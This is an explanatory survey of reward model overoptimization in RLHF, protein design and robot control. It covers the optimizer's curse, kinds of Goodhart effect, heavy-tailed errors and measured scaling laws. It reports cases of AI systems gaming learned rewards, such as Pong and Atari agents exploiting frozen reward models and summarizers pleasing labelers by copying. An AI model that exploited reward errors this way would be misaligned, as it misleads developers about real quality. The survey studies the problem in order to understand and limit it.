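# Reward model overoptimization and the exploitation of learned objectives in offline optimization and model-based reinforcement learning

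## Learned objectives and the systems that optimize them

Reward model overoptimization is a failure in training AI systems. A developer fits a model to human judgments of quality, then trains a chatbot to score well on that model. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse by the standards of the people who supplied the judgments. Researchers who use learned models to design proteins or control robots encounter related failures, which they usually call model exploitation. In each case, a function fitted to data stands in for a quantity that is slow or expensive to measure, and a search procedure looks for inputs on which that function is high.

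### The common setting

The true objective f is the quantity that somebody wants to maximize, and x is whatever the search can vary. Nobody has a formula for f, but there is a dataset D of N past cases, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), in which each y is a measurement of f(x), usually with some noise. The learned objective f̂ is a machine-learning model fitted to D. It predicts a value for any x, including an x unlike anything in D. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for an x with high f̂(x).

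For engineering design, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, set the usual method out in two steps. The designer first picks the function with the smallest average squared error over the dataset:

f̂ = the function g that minimizes (1/N) · Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The designer then searches for x̂, the input that maximizes f̂(x), for instance by gradient ascent on f̂ from a known design, although the aim is to maximize f. Exploitation means using errors in f̂ to reach a high f̂(x̂) without a matching f(x̂). The search may still improve f, but by less than f̂ predicts. Overoptimization is worse, because the search has continued past the point where f starts to fall.

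### Three cases

For the chatbot, x is an answer to a prompt q, and the true objective is how much people approve of the answer. The learned objective is a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number.

In protein design, x is a sequence of amino acids and the learned objective is called a surrogate. *Design-Bench* (2022), a collection of test problems for offline design, includes a task on variants of the green fluorescent protein of the jellyfish *Aequorea victoria*. Each design has 237 positions, each filled by one of 20 amino acids, which allows roughly 10³⁰⁸ sequences. Researchers had measured the fluorescence of 56,086 of them in the laboratory. A design algorithm receives 5,000 of these, all between the 50th and 60th percentile of brightness, and has to propose brighter ones. The benchmark does not include laboratory tests of the proposals, so a second model,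 fitted to all 56,086 measurements, provides the final score. The ground truth in this test is therefore also a learned function, though one fitted to far more data than the surrogate.

A policy is a rule that maps each state of the world to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The dynamics are the law that gives the next state from the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates both with a cart that has to keep a pole upright: the state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, the action is a push to the left or right, and the equations of motion give the next state. For a robot that handles unfamiliar objects, engineers often have no such equations, so they fit a dynamics model to recordings of past motion. A planner then turns this model into an objective by simulating a candidate plan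 step by step and adding up the reward along the simulated path. That predicted total is f̂(x), where x is the plan or the policy.

| Case | Learned from data | Searched over | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | Reward model: a score for each answer | Answers, or policies that produce them | Human approval |
| Protein designs | Surrogate: a predicted measurement for each sequence | Amino acid sequences | The property measured in a laboratory |
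| Robot control | Dynamics model: the next state, given state and action | Plans or policies | What the robot does in the world |

The cases differ in which part of the problem engineers have to learn. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process with perfectly known dynamics. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the old text with the token added. The reward is missing. In robotics, the problem is often the opposite. It is easy to write a reward for the gripper holding a cup, but hard to predict what a given movement of the arm will do to the cup.

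### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version, in which a human overseer compared short segments of an agent's behavior. The agent had to behave in ways the overseer would prefer while asking for as few comparisons as possible. The first applications were simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later used the idea on language models, and the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, became standard.

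The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning. Labelers write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains a pretrained language model to imitate those answers. OpenAI used a team of about 40 contractors and about 13,000 prompts for this step. The trained model is the initial policy, π₀, which assigns a probability π₀(x | q) to each possible answer x to a prompt q.

The next step is to collect comparisons. The model produces several answers to the same prompt and a labeler ranks them. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. These data are noisy, as two of the labelers who produced the training data agreed on a comparison about 73 percent of the time. The labelers were also contractors who had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted, so in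 RLHF the measured y can miss the real aim even before a reward model is trained.

The developer then fits the reward model. Usually this is a language model whose last layer has given way to one that outputs a single number. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

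P(x₁ preferred to x₂ | q) = σ(f̂(q, x₁) − f̂(q, x₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two points 88 percent. Write x⁺ for the answer that the labeler preferred and x⁻ for the one that lost. The training loss is the average, over all comparisons, of

L = −log σ(f̂(q, x⁺) − f̂(q, x⁻))

The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the other and grows when it ranks them in the wrong order. If the model scores one answer a point higher, the loss is 0.31 when the labeler prefers that answer and 1.31 when the labeler prefers the other. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, so developers have to fix the zero by convention; OpenAI set it so that the labelers' own demonstrations scored zero on average. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative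 to other scores. The model predicts that a labeler will probably prefer an answer that scores 3 to one that scores 2.

Policy optimization comes last. The policy π starts as a copy of π₀, receives a prompt, produces an answer and gets the reward model's score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (for InstructGPT, one called PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each episode ends after one answer. The developer does not maximize the score alone, however, but

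E[f̂(q, x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over prompts and over the policy's answers. The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the initial ones:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers x drawn from π, of log(π(x | q) / π₀(x | q))

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the new policy makes each of its typical answers ten times as probable as π₀ did, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

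The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each probability π₀(x | q) by e raised to the power f̂(q, x)/β, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores two points higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7 with β = 1, and about 485 million with β = 0.1. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from π₀ to raise the score, but a two-point difference has the same effect whether it reflects real quality or error in the reward model.

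RLHF is now one of several methods used to train language models after pretraining. The others Lambert describes include further supervised training and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where the reward comes from checking the answer. RLHF remains the main tool for qualities that nobody can check mechanically, such as tone and helpfulness.

### Best-of-n, and KL divergence as a measure of optimization

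A developer can also optimize against a reward model with no further training at all. Best-of-n draws n answers from π₀, scores each with f̂, and returns the one with the highest score. The larger n is, the harder the search presses on f̂, and a short calculation turns n into a KL divergence. Give every possible answer a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of π₀'s answers that score no higher. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws lands near the top, with probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of the logarithm of that density, taken over the winning draws, is log n + (n − 1) · E[log u], and E[log u] works out at −1/n. Hence

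KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100, this gives 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. It gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each additional 2.3 nats requires ten times as many samples.

For years, the formula was commonly treated as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible answers, equally likely. Selection can at most return the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The calculation above fails in this case because u can no longer take every value between 0 and 1. The formula is close to exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, which is usually true of a chatbot's answers unless they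 are very short.

KL divergence is useful because it puts different amounts of optimization on one axis, and later measurements of overoptimization plot quality against it. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that changes to a policy can increase KL even when they have nothing to do with the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal and barely increase it. They conclude that KL can be used to compare runs of the same method but not different methods. For example, ten nats of best-of-n and ten nats of reinforcement learning put different amounts of optimization pressure on f̂.

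### Offline data and distribution shift

An offline optimizer has a fixed dataset and can get no new measurements of f during the search. An online optimizer can propose an x, obtain a measurement of f(x), and refit f̂ with the result. It benefits from trying inputs where f̂'s predictions are uncertain, because the measurements will correct the model. Kim and colleagues observe that offline methods tend to stay where the data already support the prediction, because they can't correct the model this way.

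RLHF falls between offline and online optimization. During policy optimization, a frozen reward model scores the policy's answers and no human sees them, so the search is offline with respect to the true objective. Many papers nevertheless call it online reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps producing new answers. The search becomes online only between runs, when the developer collects comparisons of the new policy's answers and trains a new reward model. OpenAI's method allowed for such rounds, although most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT came from models with only supervised training. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining, and called this the offline setting, but by the definition used here each new batch is an online step. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems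 rarely go through the sequence of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and optimizing the policy only once, and they keep updating both the preference data and the reward models.

Between batches of labels, the difficulty is distribution shift, meaning that the optimizer relies on f̂ for inputs that are not distributed like those in D. Training makes f̂ accurate on average over D, but f̂ can still be badly wrong about a few inputs, and an optimizer that ranks inputs by f̂ will favor the ones f̂ overrates. Suppose a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 correctly and gives the remaining one an absurdly high score. A randomly chosen answer is overrated 0.1 percent of the time. With the same reward model, best-of-100 sampling returns an overrated answer about 10 percent of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63 percent.

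Those errors lie within the range of the data, though where the data is sparse. A stronger optimizer also leaves that range. In the fluorescent protein task it must, because every design in the training set is only of medium brightness and the goal is a bright one. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on recorded behavior, and the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data as the key challenge. Training the new policy depends on estimates of how much reward would follow from actions that are not in the data, and these estimates can be far too high, as *Efficient Robotic Manipulation Through Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning and Goal-Aware State Information* (2021) explains for robot arms. According to *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic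 Q-Ensemble* (2021), the risk is greater when a single policy produced all the data, because almost any improvement then requires behavior that the data doesn't cover.

Testing on held-out data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, gives little protection here. Held-out cases come from the same distribution as D, so they show whether f̂ has overfit its training examples, but they include few or none of the inputs the optimizer will end up with.

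Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, expresses the general worry: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is too blunt to guide engineering, since developers do get better chatbots by optimizing against reward models, up to a point. How far can a search optimize a given reward model, surrogate or dynamics model before the true objective falls? Which changes to f̂, or to the search, let optimization go further before that happens, and how much improvement do they give up? Designers and roboticists were working on exploitation before RLHF for chatbots was widespread. Was theirs the same problem, and did the people who built RLHF use what the earlier fields had found?

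## Why the option with the highest predicted value disappoints

Even if a learned objective's overestimates and underestimates of each option cancel out on average, the option it ranks highest will tend to be worse than predicted. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. It applies to any choice based on noisy estimates, from an oil company's choice of development plan to the choice of an answer in best-of-n sampling.

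### The optimizer's curse

Let x* be the option with the highest estimate and x′ the option with the highest true value. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, compares how much the estimates overstate each of them:

f̂(x*) − f(x*) ≥ f̂(x*) − f(x′) ≥ f̂(x′) − f(x′)

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than x′, so the middle expression subtracts at least as much as the one on the left. The second holds because no option has a higher estimate than x*. The last expression is zero when averaged over the noise in the estimates, because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the noise, and that option's estimate is right on average. The overestimate of the chosen option therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if noise ever lifts another option's estimate above that of x′. The proof doesn't depend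 on the shape of the noise, and the errors may be correlated.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are each truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54, and with 100 it averages 2.51. Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally valuable. If the three true values are instead −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 percent of the time, and the average disappointment drops from 0.85 to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, an error that Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced to their simulation.

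Estimation errors do harm only when they differ between options. Take two options of equal value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is half a point too high on average. If the errors are always identical, the chosen option's estimate is correct on average. Similarly, a reward model that scores every answer two points too high still ranks the best answer first.

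Despite the curse, the highest estimate is still the best choice if all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which is to average each estimate with a prior expectation about such options, weighting each by its precision, and choose the option with the highest result. These corrected estimates no longer disappoint on average. The correction can also change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose true values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.8, so the option with the lower original estimate is the better choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recalls a similar paper from a year later that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.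 Ben-Haim objects that, in practice, somebody has to supply the prior and the error distribution. Many offline methods instead rank options by a lower bound on their value.

### What independent noise does

The same shrinkage shows how much of a high score is real. Let f̂ = f + ε. Across the initial policy's outputs, the true value f is normal with average 0 and variance a, and the error ε is normal with average 0 and variance b, independent of f. Split the true value into a multiple of the score and a remainder, f = k·f̂ + r. The covariance between r and f̂ is a − k(a + b), which is zero when k = a/(a + b). Since f and f̂ are jointly normal, zero covariance makes r independent of f̂, so r averages zero at every score. The expected true value of an output with score s is therefore

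E[f | f̂ = s] = s · a/(a + b)

Gao and colleagues prove this formula, along with an approximate version for small, bounded errors that need not be normal.

When the true value and the noise each have a variance of 1, noise accounts for half of any score on average. The scores have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so best-of-100 has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 and an expected true value of 1.77. For best-of-10,000, the highest draw averages 3.85, which gives an expected score of 5.45 and an expected true value of 2.72. The extra draws widen the gap between score and true value from 1.77 to 2.72, but they also raise the true value by 0.95. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only effect, the true value would always rise with the score, so independent normal noise can explain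 the disappointment but not overoptimization.

Limited data can flatten the rise. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat the true values of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, about which the developer learns only through M pairwise comparisons. Write K for the allowed KL divergence and p for the share of responses that suit a given prompt. They prove that no policy can beat the initial one by more than

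√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

standard deviations of true value, however the developer fits the reward model. Once K passes the logarithm, extra optimization cannot raise this ceiling and only extra data can. Data raises it slowly: doubling the ceiling takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons. The team tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in the place of human judges and smaller reward models trained on its preferences. The law accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variance in the measured gains.

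### What makes the true value fall

In the example with both variances equal to 1, suppose that one output in 1,000 has a defect that the learned objective scores at 10, although its true value is −5. The other outputs behave as before. A score of 10 is about seven standard deviations above the average ordinary score, so a flawed output is selected almost every time the n draws include one. The probability that they do is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 9.5 percent for n = 100. The expected true value of best-of-100 is then 0.905 × 1.77 − 0.095 × 5 = 1.13.

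| n | Chance that a flawed output wins | Expected score | Expected true value | True value without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.25 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 3.51 | 1.27 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.13 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 8.01 | −2.32 | 2.29 |

The score rises throughout the table, but the true value peaks at about 1.27 near n = 45 (a KL divergence of 2.8 nats) and drops below zero near n = 350. Beyond that point, the developer would do better to take a single answer at random. By n = 5,000, the expected true value is close to −5.

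Ordinary testing would probably miss the flaw. The learned objective ranks 75 percent of random pairs of outputs correctly without the flaw and 74.85 percent with it. A random sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37 percent chance of containing no flawed outputs.

The flaw differs from the noise because its large overestimate always comes with a low true value. Correlation between the error and the true value would not be enough on its own to produce the peak. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study normally distributed errors whose covariance with the true value is c. The expected true value is then a linear function of the score, with slope (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a and b are the variances of the true value and the error. They prove that the expected true value keeps rising with the score if the true value varies more than the error. If the error is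 large enough and c is strongly negative, the slope is negative, but then optimization does harm from the start. The expected true value can rise and then fall only if its relationship to the score changes as the score increases.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the paper's basic model, a regulator who cannot observe the goal allows only states of the world where the proxy exceeds a threshold.

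Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus normal noise, as in the regression formula. They consider this kind of Goodhart effect unavoidable, because every inexact measure diverges from the goal at high values.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. Sometimes this happens because the fitted model is too simple. An analyst might leave out a polynomial's higher-order terms because they are tiny in the observed range, but selection then reaches values where they are large. In other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. The flawed outputs are an example of this second kind, because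 the true value averages half the score among ordinary outputs but is 15 points below the score at a score of 10. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The comparison fits best-of-n only loosely, because the flawed outputs, though rare, still come from the initial policy.

Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. The regulator may act on a common cause of both, on an intermediate step between them, or directly on the proxy. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades acts directly on the proxy, raising the grades without improving what students have learned. This can happen even if no estimate is wrong.

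Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with different goals, whose actions cause the collapse. The agent may know which measure the regulator will select on and arrange for that selection to serve its own goals. The regulator may also create the problem by paying for the measure. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Best-of-n involves no such agent, since it only ranks answers by score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their measured curves mainly to extremal Goodhart.

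### Heavy-tailed error and the KL penalty

The KL penalty in RLHF protects against reward model errors to a degree that depends on how large the highest scores are. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, whereas the optimal policy under the penalty weights them exponentially by score. In the example with flawed outputs, with β = 1, this policy produces a flawed output 89 percent of the time, at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. Best-of-1,000 has about the same divergence but returns a flawed output 63 percent of the time.

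Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if the scores have a heavy tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(f̂ > x) grows without limit for every t above zero. If the initial policy's scores have a heavy tail and a finite average, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average score above the target and a KL divergence below the limit.

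The construction moves a small amount of probability far up the tail. Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy copies the initial one, except that it raises the chance of a score above 100,000 from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁴. This adds about 15 to the average score. The divergence from the initial policy is roughly 10⁻⁴ × log(10¹¹), or 0.0025 nats, and a higher threshold would give the same gain with a smaller divergence. If the scores were normal with a variance of 1, raising their average by 15 would take at least 112.5 nats.

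The new policy answers like the old one in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, so if true values are light-tailed, their average hardly changes. The authors call this combination of an enormous score and no real gain "catastrophic Goodhart". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also proved, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the tail of the error is critical. Catastrophic Goodhart is an example of what they call the weak form of the law, in which overoptimizing the measure is useless for the goal, rather than the strong form, in which it is harmful.

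The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the finished text, both of which hold in RLHF, but it does not require the error to be independent of the true value. It proves only that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalized training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence. The opposite, reassuring result needs stronger assumptions. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without bound as the developer relaxes the penalty.

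Penalizing Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence can close the loophole. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π₀, so a huge ratio on very rare answers adds little to the penalty. Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio. In the example above, the ratio is 10¹¹ for one answer in 10,000, so the average is about 10⁷ and the divergence is about 16 nats. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a cap on Rényi divergence limits the average score if the tail shrinks like e^(−x^θ), even for θ below 1, where the tail is heavy. Under the same condition, the score from best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). Limiting the score does not guarantee that the true value improves, since the flawed outputs do damage even though they never score above 10.

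*Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the upper tail of each prompt's scores with one number and uses that number to balance optimistic and pessimistic selection among sampled answers.

Limited evidence suggests that real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and gain about 0.02 points of reward. Their search covered only a small part of the possible texts, but it found no sign of the heavy tail that the theorem requires. Zhang and colleagues had to make rewards heavy-tailed artificially for one set of experiments, because open reward models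 often look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

Light tails do not rule out overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues had already measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it occurs because error and true value are dependent, whereas their reassuring theorem assumes they are independent. A reviewer of the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* had welcomed the mathematics but found independence implausible, since the usual worry is that a proxy behaves differently in different domains. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* had argued that without independence the theory predicts almost nothing.

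Even unbiased, light-tailed errors can stop progress if their size depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the error has a variance of 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, whose true values never exceed 1. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because outputs with true values near 1 are the most likely in that group to pass a high threshold.

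Majka and El-Mhamdi found a case in which the true value falls to its minimum. True values average 1 before selection and cannot go below 0, and the largest errors tend to fall on the worst outputs. If the probability that an error exceeds x is proportional to 1/x², raising the score threshold tenfold cuts the expected true value by a factor of 100. With the lighter tail 1/x³, the factor is 1,000. Lighter tails thus make the true value fall faster as the threshold rises, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest. But fewer outputs reach a high threshold when the tail is lighter, so in both cases keeping the top 1 in n outputs leaves an expected true value of about 1/n.

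## Overoptimization of reward models in RLHF

A worked example can show the true value rising and then falling under optimization. To show this in RLHF, researchers need a definition that an experiment can test and many measurements of human approval, which are expensive.

### What counts as overoptimization

Fix a reward model f̂, an initial policy π₀ and a method of optimization. Let t be the amount of optimization, such as the n in best-of-n or the number of steps of reinforcement learning, and let π_t be the resulting policy. Its average score and average true value are

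Ĵ(t) = E[f̂(q, x)] and J(t) = E[f(q, x)], for answers x drawn from π_t

Overoptimization occurs wherever Ĵ rises with t while J falls. Aouad and colleagues use nearly the same definition. If J has a single peak at t*, all optimization beyond t* is overoptimization. An overoptimized policy is worse than policies the same method produced earlier, but it can still be better than π₀. A gap between Ĵ and J is not enough to establish overoptimization, because the optimizer's curse creates one even while J is still rising.

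Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does better on its training examples than on new examples from the same distribution. A reward model can pass held-out tests and still mislead an optimizer. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, where the measure is performance on a finite training set and the goal is performance in general. The term is used loosely, though, and Stiennon and colleagues call the decline in their own curve overfitting.

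Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, is any behavior that earns reward in a way the designer did not intend, whether the reward comes from a hand-written formula or a learned model. Gao and colleagues class reward model overoptimization as a special case. Overoptimization refers to how average rewards change, so, unlike reward hacking in general, it cannot be demonstrated by a single episode.

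A reward model can also do harm by copying its raters too well. Write h for the raters' judgment of an answer. The total error then splits in two:

f̂ − f = (f̂ − h) + (h − f)

A reward model can wrongly predict what raters prefer, or the raters themselves can misjudge what the developer wants. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) encountered the second problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a version of GPT-2 to summarize, using 60,000 human-labeled samples. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, skipping irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, though not to the first three sentences of the article. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries,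 the researchers agreed with the labelers 46 percent of the time and with one another about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

These summarizers succeeded if the developer defines the true objective as the labelers' approval, but they may have exploited the labelers if the objective is a good summary. More comparisons from the same labelers reduce the mismatch between the reward model and their approval, but not the mismatch between their approval and the quality of the summary. Asking the same labelers to grade the final policy will not reveal the second mismatch, and Ziegler and colleagues call that kind of evaluation "perilous". Gao and colleagues use "overoptimization" for both mismatches, but their experiment measures only the first.

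### Early sightings

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reported an early case in a control experiment. The standard method collected human comparisons throughout training, but the control collected them all at the start, so the reward model later had to score behavior absent from its training data. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to long, repetitive volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue while the policy trains.

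In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze the reward model from their best run on each of nine games and trained a new agent against it from scratch. In no game did the new agent do significantly better than agents whose reward model had kept learning, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, with the predicted reward climbing while the game score collapsed. The team could compare the two because the game score served as the true objective. When the reward model kept learning from new comparisons, annotators could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common, and the team saw only temporary drops in the score.

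The same experiments include an example of rater mismatch in Montezuma's Revenge. Human annotators penalized the character's death, although the game's score does not. Agents trained on their labels did badly, partly because of labeling errors, to which that game is very sensitive.

Language models also depended on labels collected during training, but not on every task. In 71 percent of comparisons, labelers preferred summaries of Reddit posts from a policy trained with ongoing label collection to those from a policy whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. Ziegler and colleagues found that the second policy's summaries were often inaccurate. On the simpler task of continuing a passage in a positive or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and collecting labels during training made no difference.

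Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarization policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization increased, quality fell further below the reward model's predictions, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The most heavily optimized policies had a KL divergence of around 250 nats from the initial policy.

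They tested the reward models and found errors that an optimizer can exploit. They appended "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time. A model with 6.7 billion parameters made that mistake only a quarter of the time, but both models were biased toward longer summaries.

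### An experiment with a gold reward model

Fitting a formula to such a curve takes far more measurements than human labelers can affordably supply, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a model. This gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, served as the ground truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgments.

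The procedure followed InstructGPT's. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, produced pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers held back a tenth for validation. They trained a proxy on the rest, optimized the policy against the proxy by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

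For both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α_bon − β_bon · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α_RL − β_RL · log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength β in the RLHF objective. In each formula, α sets the initial gain and β sets how fast errors in the proxy reduce it. The square root is a natural scale because, when data is plentiful, the maximum gain for normally distributed true values is 1.41 · d.

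The formulas imply that the best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the distance at the peak, as the maximum best-of-n score.) Past their peaks, both formulas fall without limit as d grows, though the data cover only a finite range. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very small amounts of optimization. They tried a version without this flaw, but it extrapolated less well.

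The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. When they then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, the gold scores were close to the formula's predictions. They found no simple formula that fit the proxy score well. Outside the laboratory, a developer sees only the proxy score, which rises steadily and doesn't show when the gold score starts to fall.

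### What moves the peak

Larger reward models can be optimized further. With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on proxy size, so a single value could be used for all the proxies, while β fell as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues interpret this fall as a steady gain in robustness to unfamiliar answers. The trends are regular enough to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

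More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Collecting more data helped more than repeating the same data. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the average validation loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

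The experiment weakly supported the idea that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through model size or the amount of training data. If so, validation loss could help rank reward models of the same kind. Developers still couldn't use it to predict where true reward peaks, because the validation pairs come from the initial policy.

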